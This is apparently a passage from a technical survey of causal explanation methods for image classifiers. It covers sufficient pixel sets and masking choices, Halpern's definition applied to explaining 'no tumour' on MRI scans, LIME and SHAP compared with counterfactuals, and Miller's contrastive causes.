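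Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), who are outside this research group, make the same criticism in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*. In one of their cases, a highlighted region is a valid explanation but has a poor deletion score, because the pixels outside it also lead to the correct prediction. Their replacement score compares the network's accuracy on the highlighted pixels with its accuracy on all the others, and subtracts a penalty for highlighting too much. A map of all four parts of the starfish would score well, but a map of only one would score badly because the other three are still enough for the correct prediction.

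Most evaluations still use deletion and insertion. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses them to measure correctness, and *DEX-AR* (2026) calls the pair a comprehensive evaluation. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes a version of deletion for object detectors that tracks the score of one chosen object, because a picture may contain several objects of the same class. This would work for a picture of four starfish, but not for one starfish with four sufficient parts.

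### Comparing networks by their smallest sets

If a picture has several sufficient regions, it is also harder to conclude that two networks rely on different things. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* compared 15 networks and found that their sufficient sets averaged between 5% and 25% of the picture. It also compared where the sets lie for the most accurate network from each of five families (EVA, ConvNeXt, ViT, ResNet and Inception), using pictures that all five labelled correctly. The average Dice coefficient between two networks' sets ranged from 0.14, for EVA and Inception, to 0.30, for ConvNeXt and ViT. For a photograph of a pinwheel, only two of the five networks' sets had any pixels in common.

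The researchers conclude that the networks concentrate on different areas, but the starfish example suggests that two networks could accept the same four regions and merely rank a different one first. The study can't rule this out because it uses only the highest-ranked set for each network. It also uses a single random seed, and without a second run on the same network we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from ReX's random cuts.

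Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, found a difference between networks that doesn't depend on which region comes first. They ran SAG's search on 13 networks, then removed squares from each sufficient set one at a time. For the transformer Swin-T, an average of about 7,300 of these smaller sets per picture still gave at least half of the original confidence, compared with about 300 for ResNet50. ResNet50 thus behaves more as if it needs every part of a set, while Swin-T's confidence falls gradually as parts are removed. They attribute much of this difference to the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network.

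In the 15-network study, the sets for wrong and right labels differed in size by only 2.6 percentage points after allowing for the networks' different accuracies. The researchers suggest using size as a warning sign for individual predictions, but they admit that its practical value may be limited, and a difference this small would be hard to notice in one picture. The location of the sets sometimes reveals more. All the best networks called one grey fox a hyena, and none of their sets included the black-striped tail by which people recognise the fox. Location does not always help, though, because ConvNeXt and EVA used nearly the same pixels of another photograph, but one called it a television and the other a home theatre.

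### Starfish or blank background?

The main objection to these sets is that they may reveal how the network reacts to blank backgrounds rather than how it labelled the photograph. A patch covering 5% of a photograph, on a blank background, is unlike anything in the network's training data. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) made an early version of this objection. Every way of removing evidence also adds some. If we paint part of a picture green, the network may respond to the green as it would to grass and become more confident in "giraffe".

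The researchers who compared the 15 networks accept that a set can be very small only if the network keeps its label on many such strange pictures. They treat small sets as a possible sign of overfitting, and large ones as a sign that a network handles masked pictures badly. This is a reasonable use of set size, but it gives up the claim that the size shows how much of the original photograph the network needs. Jiang and colleagues replaced the hidden squares with a blurred copy of the picture, and their average sets covered between 11% and 18% of it, a much narrower range than 5% to 25%. The networks and the confidence requirements differ, so this is only weak evidence that some of the spread comes from the blank background.

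One could retrain the network on masked pictures so that they resemble its training data. Singh and colleagues point out that retraining takes a lot of computation and can only evaluate a tool over a whole dataset. It also tests a different network from the one we wanted to explain.

The theory of causation doesn't help to choose a masking value. The value is part of the equation for the output, so each choice gives a different causal model, and the proof that sufficient explanations are actual causes holds for all of these models.

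### Switching off part of the network

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, show how much the choice of masking value can matter. They ran ReX on a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, with four values. The network EfficientNet-V2 labelled all four resulting sets "ibex", but none of them overlapped the animal. The same happened with a platypus.

Their alternative, ConvAD, hides regions inside the network, so the picture needs no masking values. A convolutional network computes layers of intermediate values, each of which depends on a small window of the layer below. ConvAD passes a second grid through the network alongside the picture, recording for each value whether any part of its window was visible. If no part was visible, ConvAD sets the value to zero before the next layer uses it. When nothing is hidden, the output is provably the same as the original network's.

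In ConvAD, a window that straddles the edge of a hidden region mixes visible and hidden pixels, which Chanchal and colleagues call leakage. The method works only on convolutional networks and needs access to their internals, whereas ReX was designed for black-box models. ConvAD also still uses zero as a masking value, though for intermediate values, and large blocks of zeros may also be unlike the inputs that the later layers received in training.

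The tests used three networks and 150 pictures from each of three datasets. The table gives the average size of ReX's sufficient sets on ImageNet, as a share of the picture, when the label only has to be the network's top prediction.

| Method of hiding | ResNet50 | RegNetY | EfficientNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.9% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Mean value | 3.5% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| Minimum value | 5.8% | 3.7% | 9.7% |
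| Maximum value | 7.0% | 3.3% | 10.3% |
| ConvAD | 7.1% | 7.7% | 16.3% |

For ResNet50, changing the masking value from zero to the maximum more than doubles the size of the set and also changes which pixels are in it. On ImageNet, the average Dice coefficient between sets found with different masking values was 0.50 for ResNet50, 0.56 for RegNetY and 0.65 for EfficientNet-V2. Between ConvAD's sets and the others, it was 0.44, 0.23 and 0.48 respectively. Some of this disagreement may again come from pictures with several sufficient regions, where a new background changes which region ReX ranks first. In every row of the table, the networks can still recover a label from a small part of the picture, but the exact size and location of that part vary with the masking.

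Chanchal and colleagues also pasted each set onto 100 other backgrounds and counted how often the network still gave the original label. On plain colours, the network usually kept the label more often with ConvAD's sets than with those of other methods, and the paper reports an average robustness advantage of 30% to 40%. ConvAD's sets also did better on a different network, by up to 22%. But they are larger, and a larger piece of an ibex should be easier to recognise on a new background or with another network. The paper gives this reason for discounting the good results of one rival whose sets are several times bigger, and size probably explains part of ConvAD's advantage too.

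When the researchers pasted the sets into photographs of other things, even ConvAD's kept their label only about 20% of the time, although these sets had recovered at least 90% of the original confidence. Chanchal and colleagues explain that a network's confidence on a plain background is spread almost evenly over all the labels, so a little evidence is enough to put one of them on top. In a photograph, the patch has to overturn a label that the network already favours. This supports the objection about blank backgrounds, since it is a reason to expect sufficient sets to be small whatever the network does with the full picture. (The photographs are a harsh test, though. A picture of a bus with a patch of ibex in it is arguably still a picture of a bus.)

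### Does an explanation have to look sensible?

Defenders of these methods reply that a sufficient set need not make sense to people. Chockler and colleagues say that a good explanation shows what information the network uses, even if that information isn't intuitive. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) does not claim that causal explanations are easier to interpret than other kinds. Chanchal and colleagues consider human interpretability irrelevant when the goal is to uncover how a network decides.

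This is a good answer to the complaint that a patch of tyre is a strange reason to call something a bus, since networks do pick up odd cues and a tool that hid them would be worse. But it doesn't answer the objection about masking, that the patch may not be what the network used in the original photograph. The defenders also rely on intuition. Chanchal and colleagues present the ibex and the platypus as evidence for ConvAD because only its sets contain the animal, and the benchmarks for ReX count pixels inside outlines that people have drawn.

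A strange sufficient set may reveal something about the network or may be a side effect of the mask. For example, ResNet50 may label the tennis player's shorts a racket because it has learned to associate tennis clothes with rackets, or the shorts may look like a racket only against one particular background. Repeating the search with several masking values, and with ConvAD where possible, would help to tell these cases apart. A region that keeps its label under all of them is much better evidence about the network than one that keeps it only when the mask is zeros.

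## A cat and a missing tumour: explanations that must hold across many images

A patch of starfish that keeps its label on black, grey and white backgrounds has passed a stricter test than one that keeps it on black alone. Halpern's definition of explanation, from his 2016 book *Actual Causality*, contains a general version of this test. An explanation has to work in every context in some set $\mathcal{K}$, which the person who wants the explanation may restrict to the possibilities they take seriously. Chockler and Halpern apply the definition to image classifiers. In their depth-2 model a context fixes every pixel, so $\mathcal{K}$ is a set of images.

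### Halpern's definition

Let $X = x$ be one or more facts, such as the colours of certain pixels, and let $\varphi$ be the outcome, such as the label "cat". Then $X = x$ explains $\varphi$ relative to $\mathcal{K}$ if three conditions hold:

- EX1: If we force $X$ to have the values $x$, then $\varphi$ is true in every context in $\mathcal{K}$ (the sufficiency clause). Also, in every context in $\mathcal{K}$ where $X = x$ and $\varphi$ are already true, at least one of the facts in $X = x$ is part of an actual cause of $\varphi$ (the necessity clause).
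- EX2: $X$ is minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it satisfies EX1.
- EX3: $X = x$ and $\varphi$ are both true in at least one context in $\mathcal{K}$.

For the ears-or-tail classifier, let $\mathcal{K}$ contain all four combinations of visible and masked parts. Forcing the ears to be visible gives "cat" in all four, so the sufficiency clause holds. The ears are already visible in two of them. If the tail is masked, the ears are a cause on their own, and if it is visible, they are part of the joint cause. Visible ears therefore explain "cat", and so does a visible tail. The only explanation of "no cat" is that the ears and the tail are both masked, because either one is enough for "cat" if it is visible.

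Chockler and Halpern build the definition on the notion of a sufficient cause. This is a minimal set of facts that are true in a given context, include part of an actual cause there, and would bring about the outcome in every context. In their example, three arsonists threaten a dry forest, and it takes one match to burn it down in some contexts and two in others. The matches of arsonists 1 and 2 are a sufficient cause of the fire whenever both men drop them, even if one match would have been enough that day or the third man dropped one too. (The printed example has only three contexts, and the forest burns in all of them, so one man's match already passes the test. Adding a context in which it takes two matches and nobody drops any repairs the example.)

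The definition is very demanding, because few patches of a photograph would produce the label "cat" in every image of a large set. Halpern therefore also defines partial explanations, which relax EX1 by putting a probability on the contexts in $\mathcal{K}$. A partial explanation has goodness $(\alpha, \beta)$ if

$$\alpha \le \Pr(\text{some fact in } X = x \text{ is part of a cause of } \varphi \mid X = x \text{ and } \varphi), \qquad \beta \le \Pr([X \leftarrow x]\,\varphi),$$

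and no smaller set inside $X$ does as well on both. For a patch of pixels, we find $\beta$ by pasting the patch onto an image drawn at random from $\mathcal{K}$ and asking how often the network returns the label. To find $\alpha$, we look only at images that already contain the patch and have the label, and ask in what share of them the patch supplies part of a cause.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the two numbers with the pixels that make up a cat's head. Pasting a small head onto other images will rarely change their label to "cat", so $\beta$ is low, and a larger head gives a higher $\beta$. The head has a high $\alpha$ if $\mathcal{K}$ includes images in which the rest of the cat is hidden, because the label of those images depends on the head.

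They warn that if every image in $\mathcal{K}$ shows the whole cat, changing the head may never change the label, and they put $\alpha$ at 0 in that case. But that value comes from a simplified condition that tests whether changing the head alone changes the label. Under Halpern's own clause, the head and body would be joint causes in such images, as the ears and tail are, so $\alpha$ would be high.

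### Testing LIME and SHAP with counterfactuals

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma brought $\alpha$ and $\beta$ into the study of machine learning. They argued that perturbation counterfactuals are about necessity ($\alpha$), while LIME and SHAP are closer to measuring sufficiency ($\beta$). Their experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but Chockler and Halpern took their framework as a starting point.

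The two can differ even in a tiny classifier. Suppose it outputs 1 if $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2$ is at least 0.5, and both inputs are 1. LIME and SHAP give $x_1$ much more weight because its coefficient is larger. Yet lowering $x_2$ to 0.49 flips the output, and so does lowering $x_1$ to 0.88.

The main tests used 200 people from each of three public datasets. Adult-Income and LendingClub have 8 features per person, and German-Credit has 20. For each person, Mothilal and Tan ranked the features with LIME and SHAP. They then searched for counterfactuals with Wachter and colleagues' method and with DiCE, which looks for a diverse set of counterfactuals. They measured how necessary a feature was by counting how often the search succeeded when it could change only that feature. They measured sufficiency by how much less often the search succeeded with that feature frozen than with every feature free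 to change.

The top-ranked features scored badly on both necessity and sufficiency. In German-Credit, none of the top three had a necessity above 50%, and it was often below 30%, whereas altering the features outside the top three changed the decision almost every time. Sufficiency was close to 0 in Adult-Income and German-Credit. LendingClub was a partial exception, where LIME ranked the lender's own grade for each loan first for 98% of people and SHAP did so for 73%. When the researchers asked for a single counterfactual there, altering LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to change the decision, but the top feature's sufficiency was still mostly below 20%.

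These results are less damaging to LIME and SHAP than they look. In German-Credit, each top feature was compared with a group of 17 others that could all change at once. The sufficiency test is also much harsher than $\beta$, which measures how often the label survives when the other features vary at random. In the sufficiency test, a program searched for a change that would alter the label, so a score near 0 means only that no single feature guarantees the label.

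The disagreement between rankings is harder to dismiss. In German-Credit, the two features that DiCE changed most often, in 98% of cases, were ranked 13th and 18th on average by LIME. Mothilal and Tan also examined a network that uses 222 features to predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. LIME gave most importance to the complaints patients arrived with, SHAP to demographic details, and DiCE to measurements taken at triage. LIME and SHAP scores were almost uncorrelated. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced nearly twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second, largely because the third was often the severity grade a nurse had assigned. Someone checking whether the network relied on race or gender could have reached opposite conclusions depending on the tool.

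### One vote or three

Chockler and Halpern replied that the definition in that study differed slightly from Halpern's. The study's definition requires some subset of the explanation to be an actual cause by itself in each context, whereas Halpern lets the cause include facts from outside the explanation. It also allows a contingency to hold variables at values they did not actually have, as the 2001 definition of causation did, and it always takes $\mathcal{K}$ to be the set of all possible inputs.

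They use an election to show why the necessity clause matters. Three people can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and she needs only one vote to win. Under Halpern's definition, A's vote, B's vote and C's vote are each an explanation of the victory. If only A and C voted, the cause is their two votes together, and if all three voted, the cause is all three votes. A's vote is part of the cause in both cases, which is enough for Halpern's necessity clause. A definition that requires the explanation to contain the whole cause accepts only the conjunction of all three votes, which is odd because one vote is enough to win.

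This criticism applies to what Mothilal and Tan computed, which was based on but-for causes, but not to their definition as written, which allows looser contingencies. If we may suppose that B and C abstained, the outcome depends on A's vote, so A's vote is a cause by itself and counts as an explanation. Mothilal and Tan reason this way in their worked example. The looser contingencies therefore change whether A's vote counts as an explanation in Chockler and Halpern's election example, although Chockler and Halpern treat them as an oversight with little effect.

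When several sets of the cat's parts are each enough for the label, the but-for version likewise accepts only all of the parts together. Chockler and Halpern point out that most tools return just one set, and say that these sets match Halpern's definition if $\mathcal{K}$ contains the original image and all its partly masked versions. That holds only if uncovering more of the picture never destroys the label. For example, a patch of tyre could be enough for "bus" on a blank background, but the network could switch to "minivan" once some of the windows are visible too. Halpern's sufficiency clause would then reject the patch.

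### When the necessity clause does no work

Chockler and Halpern prove that, for inputs that do not affect one another, any minimal set of facts that guarantees the outcome automatically includes part of an actual cause. The argument is short:

- Take an image that contains the patch and has the label "cat". Among all the images with some other label, choose one that differs from it in a minimal set of pixels, $Y$.
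- $Y$ must include a pixel of the patch. Otherwise the second image would also contain the whole patch, and by sufficiency its label would be "cat".
- Changing $Y$ removes the label and changing any smaller set inside $Y$ does not, so $Y$ is an actual cause, and part of it lies in the patch.

This works only if the inputs are independent. Suppose that $A$ copies $B$, that $C$ is 1 if either of them is, and that all three are 1. Then $A = 1$ is always enough for $C = 1$, but it is not part of any cause. Changing $B$ alone also changes $A$ and so sets $C$ to 0, which makes any larger set containing $B$ redundant.

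For an ordinary image classifier, an exact explanation over all possible images is just a minimal set of pixel values that guarantees the label. The theory of causation adds nothing beyond that. Compared with a search on a blank background, Halpern's definition adds the requirement that the label stay the same on every other background as well.

Chockler and Halpern add that we can drop the necessity clause from EX1 under the same assumptions. This is correct if $\mathcal{K}$ contains every possible image, but the argument fails for a smaller $\mathcal{K}$, because the image with the other label may lie outside it. Suppose a classifier returns "yes" if pixel $A$ is on, or if $B$ and $D$ are both on, and $\mathcal{K}$ has two images. In the first, $A$ and $B$ are on and $D$ is off. In the second, only $D$ is on. Turning $B$ on guarantees "yes" in both images, while changing nothing leaves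 the second at "no". But $B$ contributes nothing to the label of the first image, since $D$ is off and $A$ produces the label alone. $B$ therefore meets the sufficiency and minimality conditions for an explanation of that label, and fails only the necessity clause.

The clause can also matter when the explanation is only partial. Chockler and Halpern construct a classifier for images with one special pixel and $2n$ others, each 0 or 1. The label is 0 if an even number of the others are 0, unless the special pixel is 1 and none of the others is 0, in which case the label is 1. They give an even number of 0s among the others a probability of 0.9. Fixing the special pixel at 0 rules out the exception, which raises the probability of label 0 from slightly below 0.9 to exactly 0.9. So the special pixel meets a threshold of $\beta = 0.9$, and no smaller explanation does.

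But the special pixel hardly ever matters. If any of the others is 0, changing any one of them flips the label, so each is a cause alone and no minimal cause includes the special pixel. The special pixel can be part of a cause only when all the others are 1, so $\alpha$ is $1/2^{2n-1}$, or about one in 500,000 when there are 20 other pixels. Chockler and Halpern call the example somewhat contrived, and it depends on an exact choice of threshold. Still, it shows that a patch can pass the test for sufficiency by an insignificant margin while having almost no effect.

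### No tumour anywhere

A classifier that looks for brain tumours on MRI scans may return "no tumour", and a doctor may want to know why. A decision can be explained by what is missing. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) introduced "pertinent negatives", features that must be absent for a classification to hold. For example, a cough, a cold and a fever fit both flu and pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. That example involves only two missing symptoms, but a tumour could be almost anywhere in the brain.

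For this reason Chockler and Halpern think the usual tools cannot explain an absence. When a tumour could be in any part of the brain, every pixel matters equally to the finding that there is none, so a tool like ReX has no sensible way to rank them. ReX also builds its explanation starting from a blank picture, and if the network finds no tumour in that blank picture, the explanation is the empty set.

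*Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) reports that when the network found no nodule in a scan, rightly or wrongly, the heat map highlighted regions around the border of the image. The researchers took this to mean that the network was not focusing on anything inside the image. They may be right, but the heat map would not help a doctor tell whether the network had missed a nodule.

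Halpern's definition applies unchanged to "no tumour". An explanation is a set of pixel values that, with high probability, produces "no tumour" in whichever scan we paste it into, and that includes part of a minimal change that would produce "tumour". However, tumours are rare. Chockler and Halpern put the lifetime chance of developing a brain tumour at under 1%. Take one dark pixel from a healthy scan, at a place where another patient has a tumour. Nearly all scans with that dark pixel get the label "no tumour" because nearly all scans do, so $\beta$ is high. Changing the pixel, along with others around it, would typically produce "tumour", so $\alpha$ is high too. One dark pixel therefore scores highly on both measures, although it is no reason to think that the whole brain is healthy.

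As remedies, they propose basing the probability on scans of patients with a suspected tumour and setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ very close to 1. For example, suppose that a tumour can occur at ten equally likely sites, that nobody has more than one tumour, and that the classifier is always right. The table gives $\beta$ for an explanation whose pixels rule out a tumour at some of the sites.

| Sites ruled out | $\beta$ if 1% of scans show a tumour | $\beta$ if 40% of scans show a tumour |
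|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

If we require $\beta = 0.99$, a pixel from one site is enough to explain the diagnosis in the general population, but an explanation for suspected patients must include pixels from all ten likely sites, which is the result Chockler and Halpern want. To get the same result in the general population, $\beta$ would have to be above 0.999.

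A radiologist would normally point to the one or two most suspicious places and say why they are not tumours, rather than go through every site. Chockler and Halpern suggest imitating this by lowering $\beta$, so that the smallest explanation covers only the likeliest regions, or by restricting $\mathcal{K}$ to images in which everything outside the suspicious regions has a neutral colour. Lowering $\beta$ conflicts with their earlier advice to keep it close to 1. In the right-hand column, a threshold of 0.8 selects five sites, but a threshold of 0.6 selects the single pixel again. Restricting $\mathcal{K}$ seems safer, although someone has to decide beforehand which regions are suspicious.

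Knowledge of the subject can make explanations simpler. If we know the size of the smallest tumour that the classifier recognises, we can explain "no tumour" with a grid of pixels that could not belong to a tumour, spaced too closely for a tumour to fit between them. (If the grid is square and the tumour round, the spacing must be less than about 0.7 of the tumour's diameter, or the tumour could fit in the middle of a square.) Tumours look light on an MRI scan, so small dark grey patches would do. This method would not explain why a picture contains no cat, because cats come in many colours. Chockler and Halpern remark that cats are not marine animals, however, so in a picture of the sea we could at least leave out the water.

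### A template for healthy scans

The 2024 paper left the algorithm to future work. *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) gives one for solid tumours, implemented in a tool called nito. Nito uses the classifier and a dataset of scans to build a template for explanations of "no tumour". It does this heavy computation once, in advance, and then only projects the template onto each new scan. According to the ReX documentation, the algorithm uses ReX explanations. Since nito treats the classifier as a black box, it also works on proprietary ones. Kelly, Chockler and Blake tested it on several medical datasets, and they discuss where the implementation departs from the theory and how the method might extend to other kinds of images.

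The dataset used to build the template serves as Halpern's $\mathcal{K}$ in practice, because it determines which tumours an explanation has to rule out. Since the places the template marks do not depend on the scan being explained, two healthy patients would get the same places with different pixel values. This fits the idea that an absence has to hold everywhere, but it differs from a radiologist's explanation, which picks out whatever looks suspicious in the particular brain.

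Some of the same researchers have since tried changing the scan instead, until the network returns "tumour". In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) write that explanations based on masking are less insightful for negative classifications, because masking is a way of locating a tumour and the network has not found one. Their method first runs ReX on scans that the network labels "tumour" and stores the explanations. For a new "no tumour" scan, it finds the most similar scan in that collection and takes the pixel values from its explanation. It then picks a small rectangle in the new scan and moves the values inside it step by step towards the stored ones. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle.

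They tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions that the networks had labelled negative, rightly or wrongly. The better of their two versions uses complete explanations, which are both enough for the label and needed for it. On the brain scans, it changed the label 85% of the time while staying within 0.25 of the original on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people. On the skin lesions, it succeeded 67% of the time within a looser limit of 0.48. Two rival methods that used generative models, which learn to produce new images, changed the scans much more. When still larger changes were allowed, both rival methods outperformed the new one on skin lesions. So did pasting in the nearest positive example's explanation, but this often replaced the entire lesion. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how varied the stored collection is,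 and they have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

In one of their examples, the network missed a tumour that a human annotator had marked, but a small change, a rectangle placed on the scan, made it return "tumour". This helps in auditing a network because it shows how close the scan came to the other label. But it is another perturbation counterfactual, and it concerns only the area under the rectangle. It does not explain why the network found nothing in the rest of the brain, which an explanation in Halpern's sense would have to cover.

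Changing an input can also leave it unclear whether a decision depends on something present or something absent. *What is Missing?* (2026) trained a small network to distinguish 32 by 32 pixel images with one green pixel from images with none. A standard method, which swaps patches between two images until the label changes, picked out the green pixel. This does not show whether the network detects green in one class, its absence in the other, or both. Halpern's definition distinguishes the two labels, because one green pixel explains "green" but "no green" needs all 1,024 pixels. It cannot show which of these the network detects, because a depth-2 causal model has nothing between the pixels and the label.

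### Who chooses the images

Halpern's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend heavily on which images are assumed to be likely, whereas testing a single changed input requires no such assumption. For the cat's head, Chockler and Halpern assume that all images are equally probable in the absence of other information. Almost every image in that collection looks like television static. As with the blank background, this is a problem because $\beta$ would mostly measure whether the network can recognise a cat's head in static.

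They also suggest that the probability is that of seeing various images, which the network presumably learns in training. But a classifier learns which label goes with which image, and it can do that without learning how common the images are. A dataset is more practical, and nito uses one. In the example with ten sites, though, an explanation that is good enough for one group of patients is far too small for the other, with the same network and the same scan. The explanation therefore depends partly on the patients, not only on the network.

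Chockler and colleagues chose not to use explanations over sets of contexts for ReX because, they argue, these give much less intuitive results for images. As evidence they cite Anchors, a 2018 tool that looks for features that keep the label in most cases while the others vary. Chockler has thus argued for Halpern's definition in one paper and set it aside in another. The two positions are compatible if the definition is used for labels such as "no tumour", where looking at one image on a blank background gives no answer. For "bus" or "starfish", a patch found on a blank background is easier to understand and needs no probability, though it guarantees much less.

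## A spider rather than a beetle: contrastive causes

People who ask why a classifier returned a label often have another label in mind. In his survey of research on explanation, Miller illustrates this with the question of why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but a poor one for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because the heat would have explained that equally well.

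The same thing happens with classifiers. In *Contrastive explanation*, Miller (2021) imagines a program that labels a picture "crow". The beak, feathers and feet all contribute to that label, but they don't explain why the label isn't "magpie", because magpies have them too. Miller uses Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause to work out which causes do explain it.

### Five causes of "spider"

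Both of Miller's papers use a toy program that labels arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, from five features. (Compound eyes are eyes made up of many small lenses.)

| Label | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

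The program returns "unknown" for any other combination. The features all feed directly into the label, so this is a depth-2 model. The actual causes of a label are therefore the minimal sets of features we can change to alter it.

If the input is a spider, changing any one of its features gives a combination that isn't in the table, so the label becomes "unknown". Each of the five features is therefore an actual cause by itself, with a degree of responsibility of 1. The complete answer to "why spider?" lists all five, including the missing stinger. But beetles have no stinger either, so the missing stinger can't explain why the label is "spider" rather than "beetle".

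### A cause as a pair of values

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a difference between them, namely a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. Miller turns this idea into a definition. Let $\varphi$ be the fact, such as "the label is spider", and $\psi$ the foil, such as "the label is beetle". A contrastive cause is a pair $\langle X = x,\; X = y\rangle$, where $x$ is the value that $X$ actually had and $y$ is the value that goes with the foil. $X$ may be one variable or several. The pair has to satisfy five clauses:

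- CC1: $X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$, or part of one.
- CC2: $\psi$ is false in the actual situation.
- CC3: We can force some of the variables to take other values so that $X = y$ becomes an actual cause of $\psi$, or part of one.
- CC4: Every variable in $X$ has a different value in $x$ and in $y$.
- CC5: $X$ is maximal, meaning that no larger set containing $X$ satisfies the other four clauses.

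CC5 asks for the largest set, even though actual causes have to be minimal, because CC1 and CC3 accept parts of causes. If a candidate beats her only rival 5–0, three votes would have to switch for her to lose. One of those votes is part of the cause and satisfies the first four clauses, but CC5 requires us to cite all three.

For "spider rather than beetle", we compare the two rows of the table. CC4 removes the stinger, and four pairs are left:

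$$\langle 8 \text{ legs},\, 6 \text{ legs}\rangle, \quad \langle 8 \text{ eyes},\, 2 \text{ eyes}\rangle, \quad \langle \text{simple eyes},\, \text{compound eyes}\rangle, \quad \langle 0 \text{ wings},\, 2 \text{ wings}\rangle.$$

The pairs are separate because each feature is a cause of "spider" by itself, so CC1 doesn't allow a set of two or more. Changing all four features produces "beetle", but changing only one produces "unknown". In Miller's survey, an imaginary program answers the same question by citing only the number of legs. A person would probably answer the same way, but the definition gives no reason to prefer legs to wings.

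The contrast removes only one of the five causes here, and none if the foil is "bee". It is much more useful when the fact and the foil are alike. A bee differs from a fly only in its stinger and number of wings, and a beetle differs from a fly only in its number of eyes, so "why beetle rather than fly?" has a single answer. Miller adds that we may be able to answer such a question without knowing all the causes. Someone who knows only that an insect has four wings can't say why the program labelled it a bee, but can say why it labelled it a bee rather than a fly.

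### Two situations that both happened

In the questions so far, the foil is something that could have happened in the same situation but didn't. Miller calls these counterfactual questions. A bi-factual question instead compares two situations that both occurred. Someone might ask why the program labelled one picture "bee" and another "fly", or why a bank refused her but accepted her colleague.

The definition is simpler for bi-factual questions, because the second input shows what the other outcome required and we don't have to search for a hypothetical situation. $X = x$ must be part of a cause of the first outcome, and $X = y$ must be part of a cause of the second. The values must differ, and $X$ must again be maximal. For a bee and a fly, the answer is again the stinger and the wings.

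The two situations may also involve different programs. If an updated classifier gives a new label to an old picture, the contrastive cause can include the equation that changed. The two outcomes may even be the same, as when someone expected the update to change the label and asks why it didn't.

Miller wrote in 2021 that he knew of no work in explainable AI on bi-factual questions, although doctors in one study of AI diagnosis had asked to see past patients with similar symptoms, whatever their diagnoses. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (2025) answers such questions for knowledge bases, which are collections of facts and rules. In its example, Bob was not interviewed and someone else was. Bob would have been interviewed if he had led a research group and published in a journal, but he can't lead a group because he is a postdoc. Unlike Miller's definition, the method also covers facts that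 conflict with the proposed difference, such as Bob being a postdoc, and what the two people have in common.

Bi-factual questions are harder to answer for photographs. A picture of a bee and a picture of a fly differ in almost every pixel, so requiring a cause to differ between the two pictures hardly narrows down the causes.

### Could the ordinary definition do the same?

"The label is spider and not beetle" has the same five actual causes as "the label is spider", because both statements become false as soon as the label changes to anything else. The philosopher Dennis Temple's 1988 claim that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?" therefore doesn't work with actual causes.

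We can instead ask for the causes of "the label is not beetle". Halpern and Pearl's definition allows this because an outcome can be any statement about the variables. To make that statement false, we must change the label to "beetle", which takes all four changes. The spider's legs, eyes, lack of compound eyes and lack of wings are therefore one joint cause of the label not being "beetle", and we need no new definition to exclude the stinger. Miller comes close to this when he argues that a contrastive cause is an ordinary cause under the assumption that only the fact and the foil are possible.

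In a depth-2 model, an actual cause of "not beetle" is a minimal change to the input that produces "beetle". This is close to what Wachter and colleagues' search finds when its target is "beetle". Naming a foil is still useful because it excludes changes that only turn "spider" into "unknown".

Miller's definition and a search for the changes that produce the foil can give different answers. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that labels a bird "pelican" if it has a pouch under its beak, and "seagull" if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. One bird is large and white, with a pouch, webbed feet and no grey wing. To turn "pelican" into "seagull", we have to remove the pouch and make the bird small. But size is not a cause of "pelican", since any bird with a pouch gets that label.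 CC1 therefore excludes it, and Miller's definition returns only the pouch.

This is a counterexample to a theorem of Miller's that making all the contrastive changes together always produces the foil. Without its pouch, this bird is still too large to be a seagull. The proof does not cover cases where a change needed for the foil has nothing to do with the fact. For someone who expected a seagull, the bird's size is surely part of the answer.

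Geibinger and colleagues avoid the problem by returning what is specific to the fact, what is specific to the foil, and what the two share. One version of their method finds the smallest change to the input that produces the foil, here removing the pouch and making the bird small. They prove that this version always finds the smallest change if every feature is binary and the input gives a value for each. Another version looks for the shortest reasons for each label. It mentions a grey wing for the seagull because that is shorter than a white body and webbed feet, although the bird already has a white body and webbed feet. They tried the method on logical formulas, not on neural networks, and proved that several of the problems involved are probably harder than NP-complete ones.

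### What the person asking already knows

Miller distinguishes a contrastive cause from a contrastive explanation, which should also tell people something they don't know. Suppose the program returns "unknown" for a spider that is missing a leg. If someone knows that the animal has eight eyes and no stinger, and asks why the label isn't "spider", the explanation is the pair $\langle 7 \text{ legs},\, 8 \text{ legs}\rangle$. If they already knew the number of legs too, the pair would not explain anything to them.

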